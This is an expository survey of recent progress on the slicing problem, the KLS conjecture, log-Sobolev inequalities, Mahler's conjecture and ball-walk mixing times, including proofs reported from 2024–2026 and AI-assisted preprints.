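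Let Y be an independent copy of X. Then (X+Y)/√2 is also isotropic, and by the Shannon–Stam inequality its entropy is at least that of X. The increase can be a tiny fraction of the gap between the entropy of X and that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. For example, suppose that X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation one millionth. Its entropy is about 13.1 below that of the Gaussian, but adding an independent copy and dividing by √2 raises it by only (1/2) log 2, or about 0.35. This X has a severe bottleneck between its two peaks.

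Ball, Barthe and Naor showed in dimension one that a spectral gap excludes such behaviour: it forces the entropy to jump by a fixed fraction of the shortfall. Keith Ball and Van Hoang Nguyen extended this to log-concave vectors in every dimension in *Entropy jumps for isotropic log-concave random vectors and spectral gap* (2012), with the inequality

Ent((X+Y)/√2) − Ent(X) ≥ (Ent(G) − Ent(X)) / (4(1 + C_P)).

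Bizeul (2021), in *Entropy and Information jump for log-concave vectors*, generalised their result to pairs X and Y with different laws.

Convexity also limits the jump from above. The midpoint (X+Y)/2 lies in K, so its entropy is at most log |K|, which is the entropy of X. Multiplying the midpoint by √2 adds (n/2) log 2. The jump is therefore at most (n/2) log 2, and combining the two estimates gives

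Ent(G) − Ent(X) ≤ 2(1 + C_P) · n log 2, or L_K ≤ 2^(2(1+C_P)) / √(2πe).

A universal bound on C_P thus bounds L_K, but the resulting bound is very weak because C_P appears in the exponent. For C_P = 25, it is 2^52/4.13, about 1.1 × 10^15. Even if 25 could be lowered to 4, the smallest value that the exponential distribution allows, this argument would still give a bound of 248.

### How the problem was solved

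The question arose from Bourgain's work in the 1980s on maximal functions, which give the largest average of a function over scaled copies of a convex body. His bound on L_K was of order n^(1/4) log n. Klartag removed the logarithm in 2006 using exponential tilts, and n^(1/4) remained the best bound for about fifteen years. Lee and Vempala's KLS bound only matched it, so the first improvement through KLS came from Chen's bound in 2021. By 2023, improved KLS estimates had lowered the bound on L_K to order √(log n).

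In December 2024 Qingyang Guan proved a bound of order log log n for the slicing problem without improving the bound for KLS. The KLS arguments at the time required control of the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix during stochastic localization. Guan controlled the average of the squared eigenvalues, which is easier and is enough for slicing.

Klartag and Lehec removed the remaining log log n later that month. They combined Guan's estimate with a theorem of Vitali Milman from the 1980s and a stability estimate by Eldan and Dan Mikulincer for the Shannon–Stam inequality. Milman's theorem provides an "M-ellipsoid" for every convex body K, which is an ellipsoid of the same volume as K such that C^n translates of it cover K. The stability estimate, like an entropy jump, gives a lower bound on how much entropy a sum gains. Klartag describes the numerical constants from this proof as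 very large.

Pierre Bizeul found another proof in January 2025, based on small-ball estimates, which bound the probability that an isotropic random vector is unusually short. The argument is simplest for an isotropic body K whose M-ellipsoid is a ball. If L_K is large, K has small volume, and C^n balls with radius of order √n/L_K cover it. One of these balls must contain at least a fraction C^(−n) of the mass of K. A small-ball estimate limits that fraction to (C/L_K)^(cn), so L_K cannot be large. In general, the M-ellipsoid of an isotropic body might have been far from a ball, so Bizeul used a reduction by Dafnis and Paouris to get around this.

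In *A Deterministic Proof of the Slicing Theorem* (August 2026), Silouanos Brazitikos proves the theorem without random processes. He multiplies the density by the exponential of a quadratic function and tracks the result as the quadratic term grows, using Klartag's 2023 inequality for measures with curvature. The proof can end with the reverse Santaló inequality instead of Dafnis and Paouris's reduction. The thin-shell theorem, proved in July 2025, also implies slicing, by a result of Eldan and Klartag.

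### The proof with the constant √(5/π)

In November 2026, Klartag and Lehec published a proof that L_K ≤ √(5/π), about 1.26, for every convex body. The proof uses neither M-ellipsoids nor the reverse Santaló inequality.

Let X be a uniform point of an isotropic convex body K, and suppose that one observes it only through noise. At time t the observation is

θ_t = tX + W_t,

where W_t is a Brownian motion independent of X. The more time passes, the more the signal tX dominates the noise, whose size is of order √t. Let μ_t be the law of X given the observations so far, a_t its mean and A_t its covariance matrix. This is the form of stochastic localization in which the quadratic term grows at a constant rate.

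1. The conditional mean a_t is an average of points of K, so it lies in K. Its entropy is therefore at most log |K|.
2. The mean a_t is a smooth one-to-one function of the observation θ_t, with derivative A_t. By the change-of-variables formula, Ent(a_t) = Ent(θ_t) + E log det A_t.
3. The observation contains the independent noise W_t, so its entropy is at least that of the noise, (n/2) log(2πet).

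Together these give

log |K| ≥ (n/2) log(2πet) + E log det A_t.

The remaining task is to show that the determinant does not collapse too quickly. It equals 1 at time 0, because K is isotropic. On average, log det A_t falls for two reasons. The covariance shrinks as information arrives, which contributes a rate of Tr A_t. The random fluctuations of A_t lower the expected logarithm further, because the logarithm is concave, and third moments govern their size. The third-moment bound |T_u|² ≤ 8|u|², applied to μ_t in isotropic position, limits this contribution to half of 8, or 4, times Tr A_t. The total rate is at most 5 Tr A_t. Since the expected trace never exceeds its initial value n,

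E log det A_t ≥ −5nt.

It remains to choose t. If t is very small, the observation carries almost no information and a_t stays close to the centre, so its entropy gives only a weak bound on the volume of K. If t is large, the estimate for the determinant is too weak. The lower bound (n/2) log(2πet) − 5nt is largest at t = 1/10, where it equals (n/2) log(π/5). Therefore |K|^(1/n) is at least √(π/5), and L_K is at most √(5/π).

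Two refinements lower the constant to about 1.163. First, the expected trace falls at least as fast as n/(1+t), rather than staying at n. Second, Step 3 leaves out the entropy that the signal adds to the noise. By an identity from information theory, this entropy is exactly half the integral of the expected trace up to time t. With both refinements, L_K is at most ((1+t)^9/(2πet))^(1/2), and the best choice is now t = 1/8. An AI agent found the remark about the identity. The authors did the rest of the mathematics themselves, which is unusual among the 2026 papers on these problems.

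The same proof gets a better bound from KLS than the entropy jump does. With only C_P ≤ 25, the Poincaré inequality for quadratic forms would give 100 instead of 8 in the third-moment bound. The rate would rise from 5 to 51, which would give L_K ≤ √(51/π), about 4.03. The entropy-jump bound of 10^15 is therefore so large mostly because of the method. Letwin's quadratic-form inequality still gives a better bound here than KLS itself.

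### Why isotropic position is an M-position

A convex body is in M-position if its M-ellipsoid can be a ball, meaning that C^n translates of the ball D with the same volume cover the body. A bad choice of coordinates destroys this property. For example, the number of balls needed to cover a box of volume one, with half its sides of length R and the other half of length 1/R, grows like R^(n/2). Milman's theorem guarantees that every convex body can be put in M-position by a linear map, but it does not identify the map. The slicing theorem shows that the map can be the one that makes the body's covariance matrix the identity.

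The reason is a short volume count. Let K be isotropic, and write the radius of D as s√n.

- Choose as many points x_i of K as possible whose mutual distances are all at least s√n. The balls of that radius around them cover K, since otherwise there would be room for another point.
- Let K′ be the part of K within distance √(2n) of the centre. Because E|X|² = n, it has at least half the volume of K.
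- For each i, consider the shrunken copy (1−λ)x_i + λK′ with λ = s/(s + 2√2). By convexity it lies in K, and λ is small enough to keep different copies from overlapping.

Each copy has volume at least λ^n|K|/2, so there are at most 2λ^(−n) points. Since D has the same volume as K, s is at least 1/(4.13 · L_K), and the number of balls is at most

2 · (1 + 11.7 · L_K)^n.

With L_K ≤ √(5/π), this is less than 2 · 16^n. For example, the isotropic regular simplex in dimension 1,000 has edges of length 1,416, while the ball of equal volume has radius about 21. Even so, 2 · 5.3^1000 such balls cover the simplex, a number exponential in the dimension with a fixed base.

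For this reason, it matters that the November proof derives the existence of M-ellipsoids along with the slicing theorem. Klartag and Lehec's first proof and Bizeul's proof both assumed that M-ellipsoids exist.

### A shorter proof by transport from a Gaussian

A few days later, Kipp and Milman (2026), in *A simple proof of the Slicing Theorem via Gaussian transport*, gave a self-contained argument with a much better constant. Instead of observing a random point through noise, they move a standard Gaussian G onto the target measure μ by the cheapest possible map T, measured by the mean squared distance. This map is the gradient of a convex function, so its derivative τ is a positive symmetric matrix at each point. The change-of-variables formula gives

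Ent(μ) = (n/2) log(2πe) + E log det τ,

where the expectation is over the Gaussian. To bound the entropy from below, one has to show that T does not compress space too much on average.

Differentiating the change-of-variables formula twice gives an identity for τ in which two of the terms are positive matrices. This is the technique that Chen and Klartag used for the sharp thin-shell bound, with a Gaussian in place of their moment measure. Taking the trace and averaging gives

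E|∇ log τ|² ≤ n.

Multiplying the identity by τ² first, and then using the symmetry of the third derivatives, gives

3E|∇τ|² ≤ E Tr τ².

Now suppose that μ is symmetric about the origin, and choose coordinates in which the average of τ is the identity. Then τ is even, and for even functions the Gaussian satisfies a Poincaré inequality with constant 1/2 instead of 1. Let v be the mean squared distance of τ from the identity. Then E Tr τ² = n + v, so v ≤ (n + v)/6, which gives v ≤ n/5. The corresponding fluctuation of log τ is at most n/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E log det τ ≥ −√(n/5 · n/2) = −n/√10 ≈ −0.316n.

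The covariance matrix in these coordinates need not be the identity, but a similar estimate shows that its determinant is at most (16/15)^n. This costs another 0.032n. The entropy per dimension, corrected for the covariance, is thus at least

1.419 − 0.316 − 0.032 ≈ 1.070,

and L_K ≤ e^(−1.070), about 0.343, for every symmetric convex body. A known reduction from general to symmetric bodies costs a factor of √2 and gives L_K ≤ 0.485. The only Poincaré inequality in the proof is the one for the Gaussian, whose constant was known long before KLS.

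Kipp and Milman also report that they can raise the entropy bound for general log-concave measures to 0.99327 per dimension by applying more test functions to the same identity, with computer-assisted optimisation. For convex bodies this gives L_K ≤ 0.370, which is within one per cent of the simplex's limiting value.

### The simplex bound

The strong form of the slicing problem asks which body has the largest L_K. The conjectured answer was the simplex, for which

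L_Δ = (n!)^(1/n) / ((n+1)^((n+1)/(2n)) · √(n+2)).

The isotropic constant of a simplex is 0.289 in dimension one, 0.310 in dimension two and 0.3677 in dimension 1,000, and it increases toward 1/e as the dimension grows. There was already some evidence that the simplex has the largest isotropic constant of any convex body in its dimension. Luis Rademacher had shown in *A simplicial polytope that maximizes the isotropic constant must be a simplex* (2014) that no other polytope whose facets are all simplices can have the maximal value.

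An OpenAI preprint dated 5 October 2026, *A sharp entropy bound and the simplex inequality for isotropic constants*, proves that L_K ≤ L_Δ in every dimension, with equality only for simplices. It also proves that every isotropic log-concave vector in dimension n has entropy at least n. The product of centred exponentials attains this minimum. Fradelizi and Marín Sola had shown that the entropy bound and the simplex bound are equivalent if one considers all dimensions together.

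| Argument | L_K is at most | A body of volume one has a section of area at least |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy jump with C_P = 25 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^(−16) |
| Localization with C_P = 25 | 4.03 | 0.07 |
| Klartag and Lehec | 1.26 | 0.23 |
| Klartag and Lehec, refined | 1.163 | 0.25 |
| Kipp and Milman | 0.485 | 0.60 |
| Kipp and Milman, optimised by computer | 0.370 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI's simplex bound | 0.368 | 0.78 |

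The preprint was item 101 of 722 manuscripts released on 6 October, and within days mathematicians had found mistakes in some of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers by 9 October because of a misplaced minus sign. All three were in algebraic geometry, so the simplex preprint was not among them. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 further proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for research at this level.

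In *Sharp Minimax Gram-Determinant Asymptotics for Labelled Unit Decompositions of the Identity*, Zhang (2026) expresses strong confidence in the proof of the simplex theorem and builds on it, but does not take responsibility for its correctness. Klartag and Lehec neither assess the proof nor use its results. Kipp and Milman credit OpenAI with solving the strong slicing problem, and they took the idea of starting from a Gaussian from the preprint. But they spent several weeks with ChatGPT trying and failing to understand and simplify the argument. They complain of its many parameters and of long numerical computations whose purpose is often unclear.

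None of these papers reports an error or mentions a Lean version of the simplex proof. Kipp and Milman's computer-optimised bound provides some independent support. If the bound is right, a counterexample in high dimension would need an isotropic constant between 0.368 and 0.370.

Among symmetric convex bodies, the cube is conjectured to have the largest isotropic constant, 1/√12, or about 0.2887. This bound has not been proved. The best bound that Kipp and Milman report corresponds to 0.2928.

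### Mahler's conjecture

The simplex bound also settles a question about polar bodies. Mahler's conjecture for general convex bodies gives the best constant in the reverse Santaló inequality:

|K| · |K°| ≥ (n+1)^(n+1) / (n!)²,

where one first translates K so as to make |K°| as small as possible. Simplices attain equality. Klartag (2017), in *Isotropic constants and Mahler volumes*, showed that the sharp slicing bound implies this inequality.

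His argument considers a body K for which the product P = |K| · |K°| is as small as possible. Small projective changes of K, the kind that a change of perspective produces, cannot lower the product further. This forces the covariance matrix of K° to be at least Cov(K)^(−1)/(n+2)². Taking determinants gives

L_K · L_K° · P^(1/n) ≥ 1/(n+2).

If neither isotropic constant exceeds L_Δ, then P^(1/n) is at least 1/((n+2)L_Δ²). Substituting the formula for L_Δ gives exactly the constant in Mahler's conjecture. A slightly larger bound on L_K would weaken the resulting bound on P by a factor exponential in n.

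OpenAI already had other proofs of Mahler's conjecture when the simplex preprint appeared. *A note on consequences of Mahler's inequalities* (Lian and Xue, 2026) cites two preprints dated 22 September, one for general bodies and one for symmetric bodies, where the minimum is 4^n/n!. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) records a Lean formalisation for the symmetric case only. For general bodies, Klartag's implication therefore provides a second, independent proof.

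Zhang used the simplex theorem to prove Endre Makai's 1978 conjecture that every convex body has a linear image whose volume, divided by the n-th power of its diameter, is at least as large as for a regular simplex. The isotropic image, which has variance 1 in every direction, has this property. An estimate of Izmestiev bounds its diameter by √(2(n+1)(n+2)), the edge length of the isotropic regular simplex. The image's volume is L_K^(−n), which by the simplex theorem is at least the volume of that simplex.

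## Which stronger inequalities and other settings does it reach?

The KLS theorem gives Lipschitz functions exponential tails. Under some log-concave measures, such as the Gaussian, the tails are much lighter, and this is usually proved with the logarithmic Sobolev inequality. OpenAI proved in autumn 2026 that a log-concave measure satisfies this inequality if its linear functions have Gaussian tails, with a constant that does not grow with the dimension n. KLS alone gives the same statement with an extra factor of √n.

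### Entropy in place of variance

For a non-negative function g, let

Ent(g) = E[g log g] − E g · log E g,

where the expectations are under μ. Like the variance, this is zero for constants and positive for every other function. (It depends on g, unlike the entropy of a random vector in the slicing problem.) The logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant C is

Ent(f²) ≤ 2C · E|∇f|² for every smooth f.

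The smallest C that works for μ is its log-Sobolev constant, C_LS(μ). For the standard Gaussian it is 1.

The log-Sobolev inequality is at least as strong as the Poincaré inequality. Power derives the Poincaré inequality from it by taking f = 1 + εg. For small ε, the left-hand side is about 2ε²Var(g) and the right-hand side is 2Cε²E|∇g|², so C_P ≤ C_LS.

An argument due to Ira Herbst shows why the tails are Gaussian. Let f be 1-Lipschitz with mean zero, and let M(λ) = E e^(λf). Put e^(λf/2) into the inequality. The left-hand side becomes λM′(λ) − M(λ) log M(λ), and the right-hand side is at most (Cλ²/2)M(λ). Dividing by λ²M(λ) turns this into

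d/dλ [(1/λ) log M(λ)] ≤ C/2.

The quantity in brackets tends to E f = 0 as λ tends to 0, so log M(λ) ≤ Cλ²/2. By Markov's inequality with λ = t/C,

P(f ≥ t) ≤ e^(−t²/(2C)).

The exponential distribution has heavier tails than this, so it cannot satisfy the inequality with any C. One can also see the failure directly in the functions e^(ax) that showed its Poincaré constant to be 4. For these, the ratio of Ent(f²) to 2E(f′)² is

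[2a/(1−2a) + log(1−2a)] / (2a²),

which is 7.5 at a = 0.4, 94 at a = 0.49 and 990 at a = 0.499. It goes to infinity as a approaches 1/2, while the ratio for the Poincaré inequality stops at 4.

Every convex body has a finite log-Sobolev constant C_LS because it is bounded, but the constant can grow with the dimension. Take the isotropic regular simplex, and let f be the signed distance from its centre in the direction of a vertex. The maximum of f is √(n(n+2)), attained at the vertex. The fraction of the volume where f is at least 71.5 per cent of its maximum is 0.285^n times a factor that tends to 1/e. Comparing this fraction with the Gaussian tail bound implied by a log-Sobolev inequality gives C_LS ≥ n/5. In dimension 1,000, the simplex has a log-Sobolev constant of at least 200, although its Poincaré constant is at most 25.

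### Bizeul's analogue of KLS

The simplex fails because of a linear function. Bizeul (2023), in *On the Log-Sobolev Constant of Log-Concave Vectors*, asked whether linear functions are the only obstacle. Call a random vector X K-subgaussian if

E e^(u·(X − E X)) ≤ e^(K²|u|²/2) for every vector u.

Herbst's argument, applied to linear functions, shows that X is K-subgaussian with K² = C_LS. Bizeul conjectured a converse for log-concave measures: if X is K-subgaussian, then C_LS ≤ CK² for a universal constant C. The isotropic cube, for example, is K-subgaussian with K = 1 in every dimension. As in the KLS conjecture, linear functions give a lower bound on the constant, and the conjecture is that this bound has the right order.

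KLS gives part of the answer. A K-subgaussian vector has variance at most K² in every direction, so C_P ≤ 25K². It follows that a 1-Lipschitz function with mean zero exceeds t with probability at most 3e^(−t/(5K)). This bound can be turned into a Gaussian bound with a worse constant.

- For t up to 4K√n, the exponent t/(5K) is at least t²/(20K²√n).
- For larger t, the size of X is enough. Averaging the subgaussian condition over a Gaussian u gives E e^(|X − E X|²/(4K²)) ≤ 2^(n/2). Since f(X) is at most |X − E X| + K√n, it exceeds t with probability at most e^(−t²/(9K²)).

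So f exceeds t with probability at most 3e^(−t²/(20K²√n)) for every t > 0. Emanuel Milman proved in 2010 that, for log-concave measures, Gaussian tails for all Lipschitz functions imply a log-Sobolev inequality with a comparable constant. This gives C_LS ≤ CK²√n.

Bizeul proved this bound in 2023. He also used Milman's theorem, but took the concentration estimate from stochastic localization because KLS had not yet been proved. KLS seems unlikely to give a better bound by this route. The loss comes from distances around K√n, where KLS gives an exponent of order √n and the conjecture requires order n.

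| Author | C_LS is at most a constant times | Value for K = 1, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bobkov, 1999 | K²n | 1,000,000 |
| Bizeul, 2023 | K²√n | 1,000 |
| Li and Zadik, 2026 | K²n^(1/4) | 32 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | K² | 1 |

The result in the last row settles the conjecture. The preprint, *A dimension-free logarithmic Sobolev inequality for subgaussian log-concave measures*, is dated 23 September 2026, a week before the first paper by Song and Zhang, and came out in the same October release as the simplex bound. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in that release took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Li and Zadik, who were working independently on the same problem, note that the preprint's proof and their own both use identities from Bayesian estimation.

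### Inequalities from Bayesian estimation

Suppose that a statistician knows μ and observes a random point X of μ through noise, as

Y = √t · X + G,

where G is an independent standard Gaussian vector. The task is to guess the number f(X). The best guess is the average of f(X) given Y, and its mean squared error is the average of the remaining variance, E Var(f(X) | Y). Someone who ignores Y has error Var f(X).

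Li and Zadik show that, for log-concave μ, the inequality C_P(μ) ≤ C holds if and only if

E Var(f(X) | Y) ≥ Var f(X) / (1 + Ct) for every f and every t > 0.

For a standard Gaussian μ and a linear f, both sides are equal with C = 1. The KLS theorem with the constant 25 implies that, when the noise is as large as the signal (t = 1), a noisy observation of an isotropic log-concave vector leaves at least 1/26 of the variance of every function of that vector unexplained, in any dimension. In the dumbbell, by contrast, you can still tell which ball a point came from after adding a little noise.

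The direction that yields new inequalities has a two-line proof. Given Y, the density of X is that of μ times a Gaussian factor, so its potential has curvature at least t and its Poincaré constant is at most 1/t. Therefore

E Var(f(X) | Y) ≤ (1/t) · E|∇f(X)|².

If, at a single t, the left-hand side is at least b · Var f(X) for every f, then C_P ≤ 1/(bt). The log-Sobolev version replaces variance with entropy and squared error with a matching loss. Klartag and Ordentlich had already used much of this link, and Li and Zadik regard their contribution as a unified treatment of the general case.

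It remains to show that estimation is hard. For the Poincaré inequality, Cheeger's theorem reduces the problem to guessing from Y whether X lies in a set A of measure 1/2. If Y were pure noise, the error would be exactly 1/4, so it is enough to show that the true Y is hard to distinguish from pure noise. For isotropic μ, this holds for t up to order 1/√n, after conditioning away a rare event. This gives C_P ≤ C√n, which is Lee and Vempala's bound, without using a random process. That bound on C_P is now obsolete, but the same comparison for subgaussian measures gives C_LS ≤ CK²√n, which is again Bizeul's bound.

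To improve on it, Li and Zadik compare μ with something closer than pure noise. Draw y from a standard Gaussian, then draw a point from the law that X would have given Y = y. Call the law of this point ν_t. If y came from the true law of Y, the point would have law μ, so ν_t differs from μ only because Y is not quite Gaussian. Two estimates make ν_t useful. Its log-Sobolev constant is at most 2/t. And for small t, its distance from μ, measured by log(1 + χ²), is at most of order nK⁶t³, where the comparison with pure noise gives nK⁴t². (The χ² divergence is the variance of the ratio of two densities.) Together they imply

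C_LS(μ) ≤ C · (1/t + nK⁶t²),

and t = K^(−2)n^(−1/3) gives K²n^(1/3). Adding Bizeul's concentration estimate at small distances lowers the power to 1/4. That last step uses a bound on the KLS constant, but Chen's bound from 2021 is already good enough, so the full theorem does not help further. An AI model suggested replacing pure noise by ν_t.

The same framework offers an explanation of why cumulants of all orders appear in the October proofs. Suppose the statistician may guess only with polynomials in Y of degree at most D. In research on the computational limits of statistics, a standard bound by Schramm and Wein on the error of such guesses involves the joint cumulants of f(X) and the coordinates of X. This bound alone is too weak here because it does not stay uniform as D grows, but a more flexible method of Sohn and Wein works. It requires an auxiliary object called a certificate,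 which Li and Zadik build from a slight variant of the last step of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's proof.

### Coordinates that do not commute

Free probability studies random variables that are operators, such as the limits of large random matrices. The order of multiplication matters, and a trace replaces the expectation. In *Convexity, the spectrum of free Laplacians and geometric consequences*, Diez (2026) proved a KLS bound in this setting for n operators X_1, …, X_n, with a constant that does not depend on n. This bound implies a thin-shell estimate for isotropic families of operators.

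The operators have no joint density, so we cannot require them to have a log-concave one. But for an ordinary measure with density e^(−V), integration by parts gives E[∇V·φ] = E[div φ], and this formula determines ∇V without using the density. In free probability, the "conjugate variables" ξ_1, …, ξ_n satisfy the corresponding formula and take the place of ∇V.

The derivative also changes. To differentiate a product with respect to X_1, one replaces each occurrence of X_1 in turn with ⊗, which keeps the factors on its left and right separate, and adds the results. For X_1X_2X_1 this gives 1⊗X_2X_1 + X_1X_2⊗1. The derivatives of the ξ_j form an n × n matrix. Diez's condition, CD(0,∞), requires this matrix to be positive but does not require a potential V to exist. With a single operator, the derivative of a function g is (g(s) − g(t))/(s − t), so the condition requires ξ to be non-decreasing,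 as V′ is when V is convex.

If the matrix is at least a positive multiple of the identity, Diez also proves that the free Laplacian has a discrete spectrum, with every eigenvalue of finite multiplicity, and that a free version of Klartag's 2023 inequality for curved measures holds. The multiplicities can be much larger than in the classical case because the variables don't commute. For a semicircular family of n variables, the free counterpart of a standard Gaussian, the eigenvalue k has multiplicity n^k. With n = 2 and k = 10, the multiplicity is 1,024, compared with 11 for the standard Gaussian in the plane.

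### Average norm and average width

In July 2026, more than two months before the KLS proofs, Bizeul found the optimal bound for a product known as MM* for isotropic bodies. The proof uses the quadratic-form inequality and does not rely on KLS.

Let K be a convex body with the origin in its interior. The gauge ‖x‖_K is the smallest factor by which one must scale K to reach x, and h_K(x) is the largest value of x·y for y in K. Averaging over all unit vectors θ gives

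M(K) = E‖θ‖_K and M*(K) = E h_K(θ).

M* is half the average width of K. A ball of radius r has M = 1/r and M* = r. The product MM* does not change when one scales K, is never below 1, and equals 1 for the ball. Stretching a body can make it as large as one likes, so the question is how small it becomes in a good position. Gilles Pisier showed that every symmetric convex body has a linear image with MM* ≤ C log n. Bizeul proved that isotropic position already achieves this, with or without symmetry:

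M(K) ≤ C√((log n)/n), M*(K) ≤ C√(n log n), and so MM* ≤ C log n.

The best earlier bound for isotropic position was of order (log n)³.

The new part is the bound on M*, and its proof is short. Let X be a random point of K and G a standard Gaussian vector.

1. Let F(t) = E h_K(X + √t · G). By the divergence theorem, F′(t) is half the flux through the surface of K of a vector field with values in K, divided by the volume. At a surface point x, no point of K lies further out in the normal direction than x itself. The flux is thus at most that of the field x, which is n times the volume, so F′(t) ≤ n/2.
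2. Since h_K is convex and X has mean zero, F(t) is at least √t · E h_K(G). Therefore √t · E h_K(G) ≤ E h_K(X) + nt/2, and the best choice of t gives (E h_K(G))² ≤ 2n · E h_K(X).
3. A comparison theorem of Eldan and Lehec bounds E h_K(X) by C√(log n) · E h_K(G). Substituting this yields E h_K(G) ≤ Cn√(log n). Dividing by the typical length √n of G gives the bound on M*.

The third step uses the third-moment bound |T_u|² ≤ 8|u|², which follows from the quadratic-form inequality. KLS would also give this bound, but with a larger constant. The third-moment bound also makes Bizeul and Klartag's earlier bound on M sharp. Paouris and Pathak independently found sharp estimates for M and M* at the same time, using another method, in *Optimal mean width and metric entropy estimates for convex bodies* (2026).

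The cube shows that the bound on M has the right order, and the cross-polytope (the convex hull of the coordinate vectors and their negatives, suitably scaled) does the same for M*. For the cube itself, MM* grows only like √(log n), and is about 2.7 in dimension 1,000 and about 4 in dimension one million. The product of an isotropic cube and an isotropic cross-polytope reaches order log n. Shrinking the cross-polytope by a factor of √(log n) reduces MM* for this product to order √(log n), and the conjecture is that every symmetric body has a position that achieves this order. Any proof would have to use positions other than the isotropic one. Without symmetry, the order log n cannot be improved, since for the simplex MM* is at least of order log n in every position.

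One consequence concerns convex bodies in ℝⁿ that contain no integer points. Such a body must be thin in some direction, meaning that x·z varies by a limited amount over the body for some nonzero integer vector z. Reis and Rothvoss bounded this amount by n(log n)², and Bizeul's estimates reduce the bound to Cn log n. In October, *Strongly log-concave measures and lattices* (2026) lowered it to order n√(log n).

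### Without log-concavity

A mixture of two Gaussians shows that KLS fails without log-concavity. Choose a between 0 and 1 and set

X_1 = aε + √(1 − a²) · g,

where ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability and g is an independent standard Gaussian. Let the other coordinates be independent standard Gaussians. The covariance matrix is the identity for every a. Up to a = 1/√2, about 0.707, the measure is log-concave and its Poincaré constant is at most 25. Beyond that the density has two peaks, which become separate clumps as a approaches 1.

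Now let f(x) be 2x_1, cut off at −1 and 1. Its variance is close to 1 when a is close to 1, and its gradient has length 2 in the strip |x_1| < 1/2 and is 0 elsewhere. For a = 0.99 the strip has probability 0.00026, so C_P is at least 970. For a = 0.999, C_P is more than 10^27. So no bound on C_P that depends only on the covariance matrix can hold for all such mixtures, even in dimension one.

The example also rules out Bizeul's statement for general measures. The mixture is 1-subgaussian for every a, since E e^(λaε) = cosh(λa) ≤ e^(λ²a²/2), but C_LS is unbounded because it is at least C_P, which is unbounded.

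*Dimension-free log-Sobolev inequalities for mixture distributions* (Chen, Chewi and Niles-Weed, 2021) proves that a mixture satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality if its components satisfy one with a common constant and overlap enough that the χ² divergence between any two of them is bounded. In the example this divergence is e^(4a²/(1−a²)) − 1, which is 2.8 at a = 0.5, about 1,200 at a = 0.8 and more than 10^85 at a = 0.99. At a = 0.8 the mixture is no longer log-concave, but the theorem still applies.

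Heavy tails cause a different failure, even when the density has only one peak. Christer Borell's class of convex measures includes densities proportional to V^(−β), where V is positive and convex and β ≥ n, so the tails may decay like a power of the distance. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom is an example on the line. Its variance is finite and can be scaled to 1, but its Poincaré constant is infinite. To see this, let f rise from 0 to 1 between R and 2R and stay constant elsewhere. For large R, the variance of f is at least about R²/31 times its mean squared gradient, so the ratio grows without bound as R increases.

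For such measures, Bobkov and Ledoux proved weighted inequalities in 2009. When the density is proportional to (1 + |x|²)^(−β), a typical one has the form

Var(f) ≤ C · E[(1 + |x|²) · |∇f|²],

where C depends on β. The weight makes changes far from the origin count for more, which is what the function above requires. Without an unweighted inequality, heat no longer evens out at an exponential rate. Power describes slower relaxation as the general rule for measures with only a weaker inequality. The October proofs of KLS cannot even begin for this class, because they work with exponential tilts and with cumulants of every order. The t-distribution with five degrees of freedom has no finite exponential moments, and its moments are infinite from the fifth absolute moment on.

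## What changes for random sampling and volume computation?

The KLS theorem lowers the proven running time of the ball walk, the algorithm that motivated the conjecture, from order n²√(log n) to order n². In October 2026, a new sampling algorithm that doesn't need the theorem lowered the exponent of n from 3.5 to 3 for the harder task of bringing a body into isotropic position.

### One step of the ball walk

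In the standard model of computation, an algorithm is given a small ball inside a convex body K and a large ball around it. It can otherwise only query whether a given point lies in K, and its complexity is the number of queries. Every deterministic algorithm in this model needs exponentially many queries to estimate a volume even very crudely (Jia, Laddha and colleagues, 2020, *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS*), but algorithms that use random sampling do not.

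Each step of the ball walk uses one query, to check whether a random point within distance δ of the current one lies in K. If δ is too large, the walk hardly ever moves. For example, from a random point of the isotropic cube in dimension 1,000, the walk accepts about 79 per cent of its steps with δ = 1/√n, about 0.03. With δ = 1, it accepts about one in 1,500, because a step fails if any of the 1,000 coordinates leaves its interval. Lee and Vempala (2016), in *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture*, show that δ of order 1/√n is the best possible for isotropic measures in general.

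A step of length 1/√n changes each coordinate by about 1/n. Random changes add up like the square root of their number, so T steps move a coordinate by about √T/n. Each side of the isotropic cube has length 3.46, so the walk needs on the order of n² steps to cross it. No bound on ψ_n can bring the mixing time below this order.

### From surface area to mixing time

Suppose the walk starts at a uniformly random point of K. For a part S of K with measure p ≤ 1/2, let Q be the probability that the walk starts in S and leaves it in one step. The conductance φ is the smallest possible value of Q/p. If φ is tiny, the walk can get stuck in some part of K for a long time.

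The Cheeger constant h gives a lower bound on φ as follows.

1. Each coordinate of a random point in a ball of radius δ has size about δ/√n. Two balls of radius δ therefore overlap substantially if their centres are within a small multiple of δ/√n of each other. Away from the boundary of K, the walk's next positions from two such centres have similar distributions.
2. Call a point stuck if the walk is very unlikely to cross between S and its complement from there. A stuck point in S and a stuck point outside S lead to almost disjoint sets of next positions, so they are at least cδ/√n apart.
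3. If fewer than half the points of S are stuck, Q/p is already at least a constant. Otherwise a layer of thickness cδ/√n separates the stuck points on the two sides. By the definition of h, this layer has measure at least about h · p · δ/√n.
4. From every point of the layer, the walk crosses with at least a constant probability. With δ = 1/√n, this gives φ ≥ c·h/n, which is at least c/(nψ_n).

The first step fails in sharp corners. At a corner of the cube, for example, the walk accepts only one step in 2^n. These corners hold little of the volume, so one starts from a distribution that gives them little weight. A starting distribution is M-warm if it gives no set more than M times its uniform probability.

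Lee and Vempala's 2018 survey states the theorem that turns conductance into a running time. After t steps from an M-warm start, the total variation distance to the uniform distribution is at most

√M · (1 − φ²/2)^t.

About (2/φ²) · log(√M/ε) steps therefore suffice for an error of ε. Inserting the bound on φ gives a mixing time of at most order n²ψ_n², up to logarithms and the dependence on M and ε. The mixing time is also at least of order 1/φ, so a severe bottleneck slows the walk down. This is why Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits had to ask how severe the bottlenecks of a convex body can be.

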